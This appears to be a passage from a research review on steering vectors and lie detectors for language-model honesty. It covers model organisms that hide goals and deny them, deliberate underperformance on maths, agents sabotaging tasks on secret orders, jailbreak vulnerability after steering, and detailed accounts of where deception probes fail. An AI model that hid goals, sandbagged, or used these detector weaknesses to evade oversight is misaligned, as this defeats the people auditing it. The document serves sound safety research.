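Steering had little effect on safety for most plain harmful requests but made every model more vulnerable to jailbreaks. The activations suggest that a jailbreak moves a harmful request closer to harmless ones, so steering the model towards answering harmless requests makes it answer the harmful one too. This side effect depended strongly on the input, and adding refusals to the training data did not prevent it. However, the desired and undesired changes in these experiments were both changes in refusal, and honesty may be easier to separate from other behaviours.

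Hallucination, a model's tendency to invent facts, is closer to honesty, but the results are mixed. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that steering against hallucination usually has small side effects, but that one version of the steering caused large swings in bias and political views on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tried to keep models from learning to hallucinate by adding a hallucination vector while fine-tuning them on examples of hallucination, then removing it. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 72.3% without the vector to 4.4% at the highest strength, while the hallucination score fell only to 77.3%.

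The vector therefore changed refusal far more than it changed its target. But each result comes from a single run, and the fine-tuning data probably weakened refusal. The vector may have reduced harmful answers by blocking that effect rather than by acting on refusal directly.

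## Observations that would tell the four readings apart

All four readings predict uneven steering, so measuring it more precisely would not distinguish them. Their predictions differ when researchers change the contrast data, test a vector outside the context it came from or use a different kind of edit. In the table, A and B stand for any two contexts, such as flattery and role-play, and a reversal is an anti-steerable input.

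| Change | One mechanism, poorly estimated | Several mechanisms | Nonlinear or spread over layers | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More varied contrast data | Reversals disappear, even in new contexts | Weaker effect in each context, and new contexts may still fail | Reversals remain far from the average activation | Reversals disappear only if the variety breaks the correlation |
| Vector from A, tested in B | Works for all pairs, once the estimate is good | Works only within groups of contexts | Weakens gradually as contexts grow less alike | Works where the correlated feature has the same effect as in A |
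| Removing A's direction, then testing honesty in B | B changes as much as A | B changes only if it shares A's mechanism | B changes in part, depending on layer and position | B changes through the correlated feature |
| Decorrelated contrast data | Little change, unless a confound caused the error | Groups remain | Gradual weakening remains | Reversals disappear if the data caused the correlation, but not if the features overlap in the model |
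| Push that depends on the activation's position | No better than a good fixed vector | Better if it picks the right direction for each context | Better even within one context | Better only if it avoids the correlated feature |
| Edits at several layers | Slightly better, because errors average out | Groups remain | Much better if several layers contribute | Side effects grow too |

### How the predictions arise

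If there is one mechanism and the estimate is poor, more varied examples average out the errors that each context adds to the vector, so reversals should disappear even in contexts the examples did not cover. If there are several mechanisms, the averaged vector mixes their directions and steers each context weakly. If the representation is curved, the averaged vector works for activations near the middle but not for those far from it. If the vector tracks a correlated feature, more variety helps only if some examples break the correlation, such as honest answers that disobey an instruction.

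Testing every vector in every context gives more detail. Suppose four contexts respond equally strongly when each is steered in the right direction for that context. The table shows the effect of A's vector in each context, relative to its effect in A.

| Situation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism, good estimate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One mechanism for A and B, another for C and D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
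| Best direction turns by 30 degrees from each context to the next | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Correlated feature helps in A and C but hurts in B and D | 1 | −0.29 | 1 | −0.29 |

The last row uses the vector 0.8u + 0.6w from the earlier example, with a gain of 1 on u everywhere. The gain on w is 1 in A and C and −2 in B and D, so the effects are 1.4 and −0.4. This row also shows two groups of contexts, so a group pattern alone does not establish two mechanisms. Decorrelated data would distinguish the last row from the second, because they would change every entry in the last row to 1 and leave the second row unchanged. Another check is to build a vector in B, which should work there if B has its own mechanism but can have the opposite effect if the same confound accompanies honesty in B's examples.

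Removing A's direction and then testing B can give a result that is easy to misread, because honesty in B could survive the removal if the model has another copy of the same information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) studied small networks that track a changing quantity, such as the depth of nested brackets. After a probe's direction was deleted, a new probe trained on the remaining activations recovered the original accuracy in every case. In Jiang's simplest example, an activation holds the same value twice, (y, y), so deleting the first entry leaves the second.

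The remedy is to keep removing directions until no new linear probe beats chance, and to compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, this reduced task accuracy by 71% and 89%, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Information that only a nonlinear probe could detect may still remain.

A push that depends on the activation's position can vary in direction, in strength or, like Raval and colleagues' curved steering, in both. Only a benefit from varying the direction is evidence of curvature. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) explain in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* why varying the strength can also help. They find that natural activations lie in separate basins and that later layers tend to pull disturbed activations back into a basin. On their account, steering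 works by carrying an activation over a basin's boundary, so inputs that need the same direction can need different strengths. When they steered a model from English to Chinese, choosing the strength separately for each input cut non-Chinese tokens by 19%. They did not test honesty, but their result suggests a control that keeps the direction fixed and varies the strength by input.

### Results that fit every reading

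Unequal effect sizes are the least informative result, because some contexts are harder to steer with any vector. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, steered models towards admitting that a hint in the prompt had come up in their reasoning. They built vectors from four kinds of hint and tested them on all four, then did the same with three datasets. In the largest model, Gemma-3 12B, vectors built and tested on the same dataset raised the share of admissions by 26 percentage points on one dataset and by 6 on another. But the size of the effect depended mainly on which hint or dataset they tested a vector on, and much less on which one they built it from.

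A fairer measure of transfer is therefore

transfer ratio = (effect of A's vector in B) / (effect of B's own vector in B)

Suppose A's vector raises the margin by 2 in A and by 0.6 in B. If B's own vector also raises it by only 0.6 in B, the transfer ratio is 1, so the smaller effect in B is not a sign of poor transfer.

Low cosine similarity between vectors does not show that they work through separate mechanisms. Luikham's vectors were nearly perpendicular but still reduced deception in each other's contexts. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) also found that intervening on one direction can affect another even if the two are perpendicular.

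The similarity may also depend on the layer. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, gave Llama-3.1-8B true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction, they subtracted the mean activation for false statements from the mean for true ones. The two directions were roughly parallel at first, became perpendicular in later layers and ended up nearly opposite. A researcher who compared them at a single layer could find one shared direction, two unrelated ones or two opposite ones.

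The late reversal may occur because late activations mainly represent the coming answer, and a lying model answers "False" to true statements. Yang and colleagues found the same rotation when the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint, so the rotation is not specific to honesty.

A single vector may fail because the experimenter chose the wrong layer, token or strength. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, one model, Qwen-3.5 9B, hardly responded to vectors from two datasets when tested on those same datasets, but the same vectors worked on a third. In Luikham's experiment, the best steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for uninstructed deception had an AUROC of only 0.60, compared with 0.98 on the answer. Someone who looked for steering vectors only where a probe worked well would have missed them.

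A single successful vector is equally inconclusive. It may act like an instruction to be truthful, as Herbster and colleagues' vector might, or it may just raise the logits of words such as "true" and "honest". Gupta (2026) proposes a test for the second possibility in *Liar, Liar* but has not yet reported results. The experimenter removes the part of the vector that directly changes the logits of selected words, then measures how much of the steering effect remains. Any remaining effect must come from how later layers process the vector or from its effect on other words.

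### Local directions and curves

Several mechanisms can become impossible to distinguish from a curve. Suppose the best honesty direction turned smoothly through a full circle as prompts changed. If 36 fixed vectors were spaced 10 degrees apart around that circle, one would always lie within 5 degrees of the best direction and achieve at least 99.6% of its effect. Steering experiments are far too noisy to detect a difference of at most 0.4%, and a model with 36 neighbouring mechanisms would work in almost the same way as one with a curve.

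If there are only two mechanisms, averages can hide them. Suppose honesty depends on u₁ under flattery and on a perpendicular direction u₂ under an order to lie. Prompts in which the user insists more and more strongly on an answer fall between these extremes, and each prompt engages one mechanism or the other. If 30% of the prompts at some level of insistence engage u₂, the difference of means points along 0.7u₁ + 0.3u₂, which is 23 degrees from u₁. As this share grows, the average turns gradually towards u₂, as it would on a curve.

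Measuring the effect of steering on each prompt would distinguish two mechanisms from a single direction that turns. If there are two mechanisms, steering along u₁ would have its full effect on 70% of these prompts and none on the other 30%. If the best direction had really turned by 23 degrees, steering along u₁ would have 92% of the full effect on every prompt.

### Swapping internal states between inputs

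An *interchange intervention* copies an internal activation from a model's run on one input into its run on another. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" to a neutral question and "Sydney" to a user who prefers Sydney. If copying an activation from the second run into the first changes the answer to "Sydney", something in that activation caused the change.

To test a single direction v̂, an experimenter can swap only the component along it:

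h′ = h + ((h_source − h) · v̂)v̂

If the receiving activation scores 1 along v̂ and the source scores 4, the swap adds 3. The model's own activations therefore determine the size of the push, so there is no need to choose one strength for all inputs. Taking v̂ from context A and both runs from context B shows whether A's direction carries the difference between honest and dishonest answers in B.

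Interchange can also locate the components involved. Yang and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads in an honest run with their averages from lying runs. Replacing a handful of heads produced most of the change in the model's answers and most of the rotation, while replacing the same number of random heads had almost no effect on either. They conclude that the lying and the rotation have a common cause, not that one causes the other.

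Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked the attention heads in 12 models in two ways: by how strongly each head responded to whether a user's claim was wrong, and by how strongly it responded to whether a plain statement was false. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings. In Gemma-2-2B, Pandey also traced individual connections between heads by swapping their states, and the connections' effects correlated at 0.97 or more across flattery, false statements and instructed lying. But when the model agreed with opinions, where no fact was at stake, some of the same heads wrote along a nearly perpendicular direction, so contexts can share components without sharing a direction.

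These results are stronger evidence of a shared mechanism for recognising false claims than of one for lying. Two of the contrasts compare true claims with false ones, and flattery and instructed lying shared fewer of their top heads, 25% to 74% in seven models. However, silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised flattering agreement from 28% to 81% and left factual accuracy at about 70%, so these heads affect more than recognition. In 70-billion-parameter models, replacing the shared heads' outputs with averages no longer showed that those heads were necessary, probably because other components carry the same information.

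Swaps can also mislead. Jiang cites earlier work in which changing part of an activation altered the output through a normally inactive pathway.

### Compensation by later layers

Removing part of a model often has less effect than expected because other parts make up for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes cases where removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes part of this compensation to the rescaling step before the output, which on average made up for about 30% of an attention head's direct effect.

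In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) traced the compensation with graded interchange interventions. Four models judged pairs of statements that differed in a single fact, which made one true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the difference in the answers. Ahmad and colleagues changed the activation of these neurons step by step, from its normal value on one statement towards its value on the other.

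Many later components opposed the neurons even in the unmodified model, and this opposition weakened in proportion to the signal. Of the 81 later directions examined, 52 behaved this way, while 16 reinforced the signal. The rescaling step explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked.

Suppose the main neuron adds 4 to the margin for the correct answer and a later component subtracts half of that signal, leaving a margin of 2. Deleting the neuron also removes the subtraction, so the margin falls by 2 instead of 4. An experimenter who expected a fall of 4 might wrongly conclude that a backup mechanism had supplied the missing 2.

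The same opposition can make a steering vector seem to fail. If later layers cancel 25% of a push on factual questions and 90% of it under flattery, a push of 2 has an effect of 1.5 in one context and 0.2 in the other, which looks as if flattery had its own mechanism. To check, researchers can record the activation's score along the vector at every later layer. If the score falls back under flattery and the effect returns when they hold the score in place, later layers were cancelling the push. If the score stays high and the answer still doesn't change, a separate mechanism is more likely but not certain, because components that write along other directions can also oppose the push.

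Ahmad and colleagues studied only true-or-false judgements at a single token, not lying. In longer answers, a model can also recover from steering as it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic and found that in 3.8% of cases it openly corrected itself and returned to the question while the steering was still active. The measured effect of a vector can therefore differ between the first answer token and the complete answer.

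### A crossed experiment

Luikham tested each vector in each context, but two contexts are too few to show whether transfer occurs in groups or weakens gradually. A more decisive experiment would use one model, such as Llama-3.3-70B, and five contexts: an order to lie, flattery, role-play, a financial incentive, and a hidden goal that a truthful answer would reveal. It would also include a series of increasingly insistent prompts between flattery and the order to lie.

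All contexts would use the same 1,000 facts, half for building vectors and half for testing, so that topic could not explain differences between contexts. The model would have to answer questions about each fact correctly in ten neutral wordings. A stranger's opinion should also be unlikely to change the model's beliefs about these facts, because otherwise flattering answers might be sincere.

For each context, the researchers would compute steering vectors as differences of means from 50, 150 and 500 of the model's own pairs of honest and dishonest answers. They would use ordinary pairs first, then pairs in which honesty varies independently of obedience, of how probable the answer is and of the word "Yes", much as von Klinski and colleagues did for lie detectors. They would take vectors from both the prompt and the answer. They would also compute joint vectors from four contexts and test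 them on the fifth. As controls, they would steer with twenty random vectors and with vectors from pairs with shuffled labels, to measure how much a push in any direction changes the answers.

**Layers and strengths.** The researchers would steer at four depths separately and then at all four together, with six strengths in each direction. Like Sadeghi and Becker, they would compare vectors at equal side effects on neutral text. The edit at four layers would have the same total budget as an edit at one. Neutral text may not reveal damage to factual answers, so they would also limit how much steering changes answers to the same questions when there is no pressure to lie.

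**Removal.** For each context, researchers would remove its directions until no new probe could detect honesty there, then test the model in the other contexts. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of models that give up correct answers under pressure, uses two useful safeguards. It compares only questions that the model initially answers correctly both with and without the removal. It also removes a direction that failed an earlier test, to check that removal does not change behaviour generally.

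**Measurement.** For every fact, the researchers would record the margin between the honest and the dishonest answer in eight versions of the question, using four wordings and both answer orders. An input would count as a reversal if steering lowered the margin in at least seven versions. This would happen 3.5% of the time if each version were independently as likely to fall as not, but different wordings of one question tend to agree, so the random vectors give a better baseline. The results should list the shares of inputs that improved, stayed the same and reversed for each pair of contexts. Like Nguyen and colleagues, the researchers would count changed answers separately in each direction. They should compute confidence intervals by resampling facts, since answers about the same fact are not independent. A sample of complete answers would show whether the model recovers after the first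 token.

### Patterns that would count against each reading

The researchers should choose their thresholds before they see any results. The values below are judgement calls, but they are specific enough to fail.

| Reading | Pattern that would count against it |
|---|---|
| One mechanism, poorly estimated | Reversals in a new context are as common with 500 pairs from each of four contexts as with 50 pairs from one, although that context's own vector works there |
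| Several mechanisms | Transfer ratios are at least 0.8 for all pairs of contexts, and removing one context's directions affects all contexts about equally |
| Nonlinear representation | A push with a varying direction does no better than a fixed direction with a varying strength, and the best direction does not turn as the user becomes more insistent |
| Representation spread over layers | Steering at the best single layer works as well as steering at four layers with the same side effects |
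| Correlated features | Decorrelated data leave the reversals unchanged, and the vector's effect on features such as obedience does not predict which inputs reverse |

The second condition for correlated features covers overlap inside the model. If the features overlap there, reversals should be most common where steering changes the other feature most, even when the data has been decorrelated.

Mixtures are likely, and they can be detected from the transfer ratios. Suppose the shared direction and each context's own direction are all perpendicular and of length one, and the best direction in each context is 0.77 times the shared direction plus 0.63 times that context's own. Each best direction then has its full effect in its own context and about 60% of that effect in every other. Ratios near 0.6 for all pairs would therefore suggest a shared mechanism combined with specific ones, rather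 than a single direction or fully separate ones. If the ratios rose to 0.9 with decorrelated data, much of the apparent specificity would have come from confounds.

The experiment could also fail to separate the readings. If a context's own vectors steer the model no better than random vectors do in that context, the denominator of its transfer ratios is close to zero, and weak transfer into that context is not evidence for a separate mechanism.

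## What each reading means for safety arguments that rely on lie detection

Before releasing a model, a developer may want to show that it has no hidden harmful goal. One approach is to ask the model and run a lie detector on its answer. The developer would make this argument in a written *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case must also state the conditions under which its argument holds.

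With a lie detector, the argument would run roughly as follows:

1. In tests, the detector caught nearly all lies.
2. It will therefore catch nearly all lies in untested situations too.
3. The new model denies having a harmful goal, and the detector does not flag the denial.
4. The model therefore probably does not believe that it has such a goal.

The second step is the hard one. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI safety argument for jumping from evidence to a claim with no reasoning in between, and a lie-detection argument could easily do the same at this step. They also object to calling a system safe because its developer found no problems before release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the case for their safety.

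How reliable a detector must be depends on its purpose. In what Cooney and colleagues call the *weak hope*, the detector is one auditing tool among many, and it can be useful even if it only picks up something correlated with lying. In the *strong hope*, it supports confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as at least a 95% chance that the model does not believe it has a certain goal.

Suppose other evidence leaves a probability p that the model has a hidden goal, which it would deny. If the detector misses a share m of lies and wrongly flags a share f of honest denials, the probability of a hidden goal after an unflagged denial is

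pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If 20% of a model's statements are lies, and the detector misses 1% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest statements, then about 0.3% of the statements it passes are lies. With the other two rates unchanged, keeping that share below 5% requires a miss rate under about 21%. A safety argument that treats a pass as evidence of honesty therefore depends on knowing the miss rate for the kind of lie at issue, and nobody may have tested the detector on that kind.

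### Steering as evidence about untested lies

Steering experiments seem to offer a reason to expect a lie detector to work on lies unlike those it was tested on. If the detector reads a direction that controls honesty in every context, any lie should be detectable along that direction. We would have no such guarantee for a detector that reads only the wording of a reply.

A vector can steer well without matching the direction the model normally uses, and a lie detector's cut-off that works in one context may fail in another. A developer would have to check for each problem separately.

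Failed steering doesn't discredit a detector either. Ying and colleagues' general direction detected dishonesty well but steered badly. Political censorship may be another example, since steering also did comparatively poorly there. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested lie detection on Casademunt and colleagues' 90 questions with newer Chinese models. In every model except the smallest, all four probes separated false answers from true ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. However, the test used only answers that another model had rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which excluded more than 80% of the answers.

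### Pooling evidence across contexts

Suppose a detector catches all 300 lies in a test. If every lie has the same chance m of going undetected, independently of the others, the probability of this result is (1 − m)³⁰⁰. This probability falls to 5% when m is about 1%, so the upper limit on the miss rate is about 1% at 95% confidence.

Suppose the 300 lies come from ten contexts, 30 from each, and the miss rate in one context can't be used to predict the rate in the others. The limit for each context is then based on 30 lies.

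| What the limit covers | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| All contexts, if they share one miss rate | 1.0% |
| One tested context on its own | 9.5% |
| All ten tested contexts at once | 16% in each |
| An eleventh context | None |

The 1% limit still holds for the average of the ten contexts. But the miss rate could be nearly 10% in one context and zero in the others, and a deceptive model may lie mostly in that one. Lowering the limit to 1% for each context would require about 300 test lies per context, or 3,000 in total.

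Testing fewer lies in each of more contexts would help with untested contexts. One lie from each of 300 contexts, chosen at random from all the contexts that occur in deployment, would put an upper bound of 1% on the average miss rate across those deployment contexts. But nobody has a complete list of them, and researchers test the ones they know how to construct.

Whether a developer can pool lie-detection results from different contexts depends on why steering is uneven. If honesty has one mechanism and its direction was poorly estimated, better data may fix the detector. Success on flattery would then count as evidence about role-play, provided the detector's errors are similar in both contexts. A probe along 0.8u + 0.6w may miss lies at different rates in each context, even if u alone controls honesty. The developer also has to test the detector again after retraining it, because the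 old results came from a different detector.

If a model uses several mechanisms for honesty, the evidence for a lie detector covers only the contexts that researchers sampled. The safety case would have to list those contexts, and the developer would need a way to notice when the model is in a different one. The crossed experiment could show which contexts are similar enough to pool.

If the representation is curved, a linear detector may be accurate near the activations it was tested on and wrong further away. The developer could record the region those activations occupied and disregard scores from outside it, but it is hard to decide what counts as outside in a space with thousands of dimensions. If honesty is spread over layers, a detector that uses only one layer could miss lies that are detectable in others.

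Correlated features are more dangerous because additional tests can create false confidence. Suppose the model was instructed to tell every lie in the tests, and the detector responds to obedience. Testing thousands of such lies would push the upper bound on the miss rate close to zero, but a model that later lied against its instructions would look more honest than usual. If the detector flagged 1% of these later lies and 50% of honest denials, an unflagged denial would raise the probability of a hidden goal from 20% to 33%.

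Detectors do reverse in practice. Liars' Bench, the collection of lies that Al Zami and colleagues used, varies the reason for lying and whether the belief is about the world, the model itself or something hidden from the user. In Moustafa and colleagues' tests on Mistral-Small, a probe that read the activations after a question about whether the last reply was deceptive had an AUROC of 0.12 on false denials of hazardous knowledge and caught 2% of them. A new probe trained on half of these examples reached 0.95 on the other half, though it may have relied partly on the wording of the denials.

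### Establishing what a model believes

The pooling calculation also assumes that the examples labelled as lies in the test set really are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers have few examples they can confidently label. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to achieve an outcome. This is narrower than lying, but most of the difficulties apply to both.

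A model's false statement may be a reflex. A stick insect deceives predators without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned to respond to the name without representing what Alice will believe. To tell a reflex from a strategy, researchers would need to vary the circumstances, such as what the listener already knows, and see whether the model adapts.

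It is also unclear whether a false statement made in role-play counts as a lie. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a guard at a secret facility who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing the guard's rigid posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher. Herbster and colleagues and Góral and colleagues both achieved honesty gains on MASK, but these gains may therefore partly reflect a change in how models play fictional characters.

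A prompt can also change the belief itself. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. Asking a model to stop role-playing almost always made it drop its MASK character, and telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same lasting effect. Gemini may have come to believe that it was Qwen, which would make its false answer sincere.

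One remedy is to read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. A written plan to deceive is usually clear evidence of deception. But labels based on such plans cannot show whether a detector would catch deception the model never writes down.

Cooney and colleagues describe a related circularity. To verify that a test statement is a lie, researchers must first establish what the model really believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. Every verified lie is therefore one that some method could detect in at least one setting. The lies that matter most may not be detectable, so a detector could have a low miss rate on verified lies and a higher one on these.

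### Lies by prompt and lies by training

Cooney and colleagues built two kinds of tests. In the first, prompts gave models a reason to lie about trivia questions that they answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The researchers tested 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71.

For the second, they trained 13 model organisms from two Qwen models. One kind assumed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender, and another deliberately failed maths questions in English. The researchers kept only answers in which the chain of thought clearly showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected other tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms acted on their hidden belief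 in 60% of such cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one.

Three of the detectors did not read the chain of thought. The first was a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions. The second used the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the third was a probe that read the activation at the model's answer to "did you lie?". The table shows median results. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

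| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the chain of thought, reached 0.82 on trained lies. But the researchers had selected lies that the chain of thought revealed, which gave this detector an advantage.

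The instruction probe still ranked trained lies above honest answers fairly often, but its cut-off had become almost useless. Cooney and colleagues had set the cut-off so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. Mistakes in setting a cut-off can greatly change the measured detection rate. The original study reported that the instruction probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found that it caught 73.2% after they corrected an apparent error in how the released code set the cut-off.

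The researchers also gave ordinary models the secret about the user's gender in a prompt. The instruction probe and the unrelated questions still performed close to chance, so they fail on this type of lie regardless of training. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. The researchers trained a new probe for every organism, so an outdated direction cannot explain the decline. Fine-tuning may have created a different mechanism for lying, or the model may no longer represent a denial it has practised many times as a lie.

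### Transfer to new types of lies

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to say whether they had just lied. They collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings, including flattery, factual lies and deliberate underperformance. After fine-tuning on half of the lie types, Gemma 3 models reached an AUROC of 0.95 on those types, up from 0.60, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half. Combining more datasets did not improve transfer.

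Training on denials of the ability to draw with text characters transferred well to deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lies. This fits both correlated features and separate mechanisms, since denials of ability could share a mechanism as well as wording.

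Some of the labels were also doubtful, since about 25% changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information about each case. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may have no access to the reason for its answer, may be responding by reflex, or may hold different beliefs in different roles. If any of these is true, a detector's failure to flag the answer would not be evidence against a shared honesty direction.

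Good transfer can also be misleading, as the Aletheia's Quest contest showed in July 2026. Nineteen teams built lie detectors for three model families, some with access to the models' internal states and some without. EleutherAI, the research group that led for most of the month, achieved an AUROC of 0.945 with internal access and 0.926 without. The team that overtook it on the last day reached about 0.97 and 0.95. These scores are from the public leaderboard, and the final ranking depends on separate test data.

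Detectors that read only text did so well partly because a second model can check facts. In a follow-up experiment, EleutherAI selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same apology for not knowing the answer. The reply contained no clue, but three judge models still separated false denials from honest ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question was an even better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. The judges apparently used their own knowledge to estimate Gemma's. That would not work for a hidden goal, because there is no reason to expect a judge to have the same goal.

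Probes read the suspect model directly, but when EleutherAI later checked five linear probes on a wider set of lies, all five tended to rate honest responses as more deceptive than lies on at least one dataset. In its final entry, the group therefore used a probe only on conversations that involved tools and contained no claims the judge could check.

### Targeted probes or one broad probe

Researchers have responded to these failures in two ways. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) recommend a separate probe for each kind of deception that worries a developer. They wrote pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and trained a probe on each pair. The table shows average AUROCs on ten datasets of deception by Gemma-2-9B.

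| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and dishonest instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

On MASK questions about known facts, the probe for lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. But choosing the best of many probes after seeing the results makes targeting look better than it would be in practice, so Natarajan and colleagues also created data for each type in advance. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16 types but ranked among the best three on only eight.

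This approach assumes there are several mechanisms, and the evidence for that is mixed. The scores of six of the 16 probes were highly correlated, and Natarajan and colleagues accept that part of what their probes detect is a shared signal. Different instructions may also introduce different confounds, so a matching probe could perform best because its confound happens to fit the dataset. Using many probes also increases false alarms. If each of 16 probes independently flagged 1% of honest answers, together they would flag about 15%. A type of deception that nobody anticipated would still have no probe of its own.

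Hollinsworth and colleagues instead trained one probe on many kinds of falsehood. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks. In most of them, the model gives a true or false answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the model says "Yes" or "No". All four combinations occur, so neither word is always the honest one. In nearly all the transcripts, the text or common knowledge shows whether the last reply is false.

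Their most flexible probe, the *axial probe*, is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. They compared it with simpler probes, including an average of linear probes from several layers. The approach assumes that different lies share a signal, that narrow training data estimate it poorly, and that no single layer or token contains all of it. It therefore combines the first and third readings, and the balanced answers also address some correlated features.

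One test involved sabotage, in which AI agents followed secret orders to do something harmful alongside a normal task. On one benchmark, the best probe detected the harmful steps with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. More training examples helped, but with at least 15,000 examples, spreading the same number over more families made little difference. If each family involved its own mechanism, variety would probably matter more. But all the agents had explicit orders, so the test covers only a narrow range of reasons to deceive.

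The test closest to a safety argument used model organisms that deny a hidden behaviour, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The detector had to separate these false denials from honest denials of behaviours the organism did not have. The last column shows the share of lies the axial probe caught when it wrongly flagged at most 2% of honest denials.

| Hidden behaviour | AUROC | Lies caught |
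|---|---|---|
| Promotes a fictional cloud provider | 0.997 | 94% |
| Avoids requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 50% |
| Praises the work of Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% |
| Promotes itself over other models | 0.90 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 48% |
| Fails maths questions in English | 0.63 | 5% |

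The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 and the average of linear probes had 0.90, so a curved representation isn't needed to explain these results. The model's preference for "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it had been truthful also scored 0.91.

In a separate comparison on the seven organisms from Cooney and colleagues, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the older "did you lie?" probe. Linear probes trained on FIBS using a single deeper layer scored between 0.74 and 0.86, so using more layers and tokens seems to account for at least about half the improvement. The two studies also used different questions and training data, and the 0.75 figure includes a second base model.

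Two of the organisms show that a model can pass a lie detector honestly and still be unsafe. The first promotes the cloud provider only to business customers. When its prompt identified the user as a business customer, the probe flagged 94% of its denials that it had a hidden goal, compared with 2% when it was talking to a free user. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may sincerely believe it has no hidden goal when it talks to free users. An auditor who asked in that context would get an unflagged denial, and the model would go on promoting the provider to businesses.

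The second is the model organism that fails maths questions. Including an example of it failing one in the conversation raised the AUROC for detecting its denials from 0.63 to 0.93. Without the example, the organism may not have recognised that its denial was false.

The detector caught a median of 40% of lies across the eight organisms. This may be optimistic for a real audit, because Hollinsworth and colleagues set each cut-off using denials they knew to be honest. Even so, a 60% miss rate is far above the 21% that the strong hope required in the earlier example. With a 2% false-alarm rate, an unflagged denial would lower the probability of a hidden goal from 20% to only 13%, while a flagged one would raise it to 83%. Asking more questions would help only if the detector's errors varied between questions.
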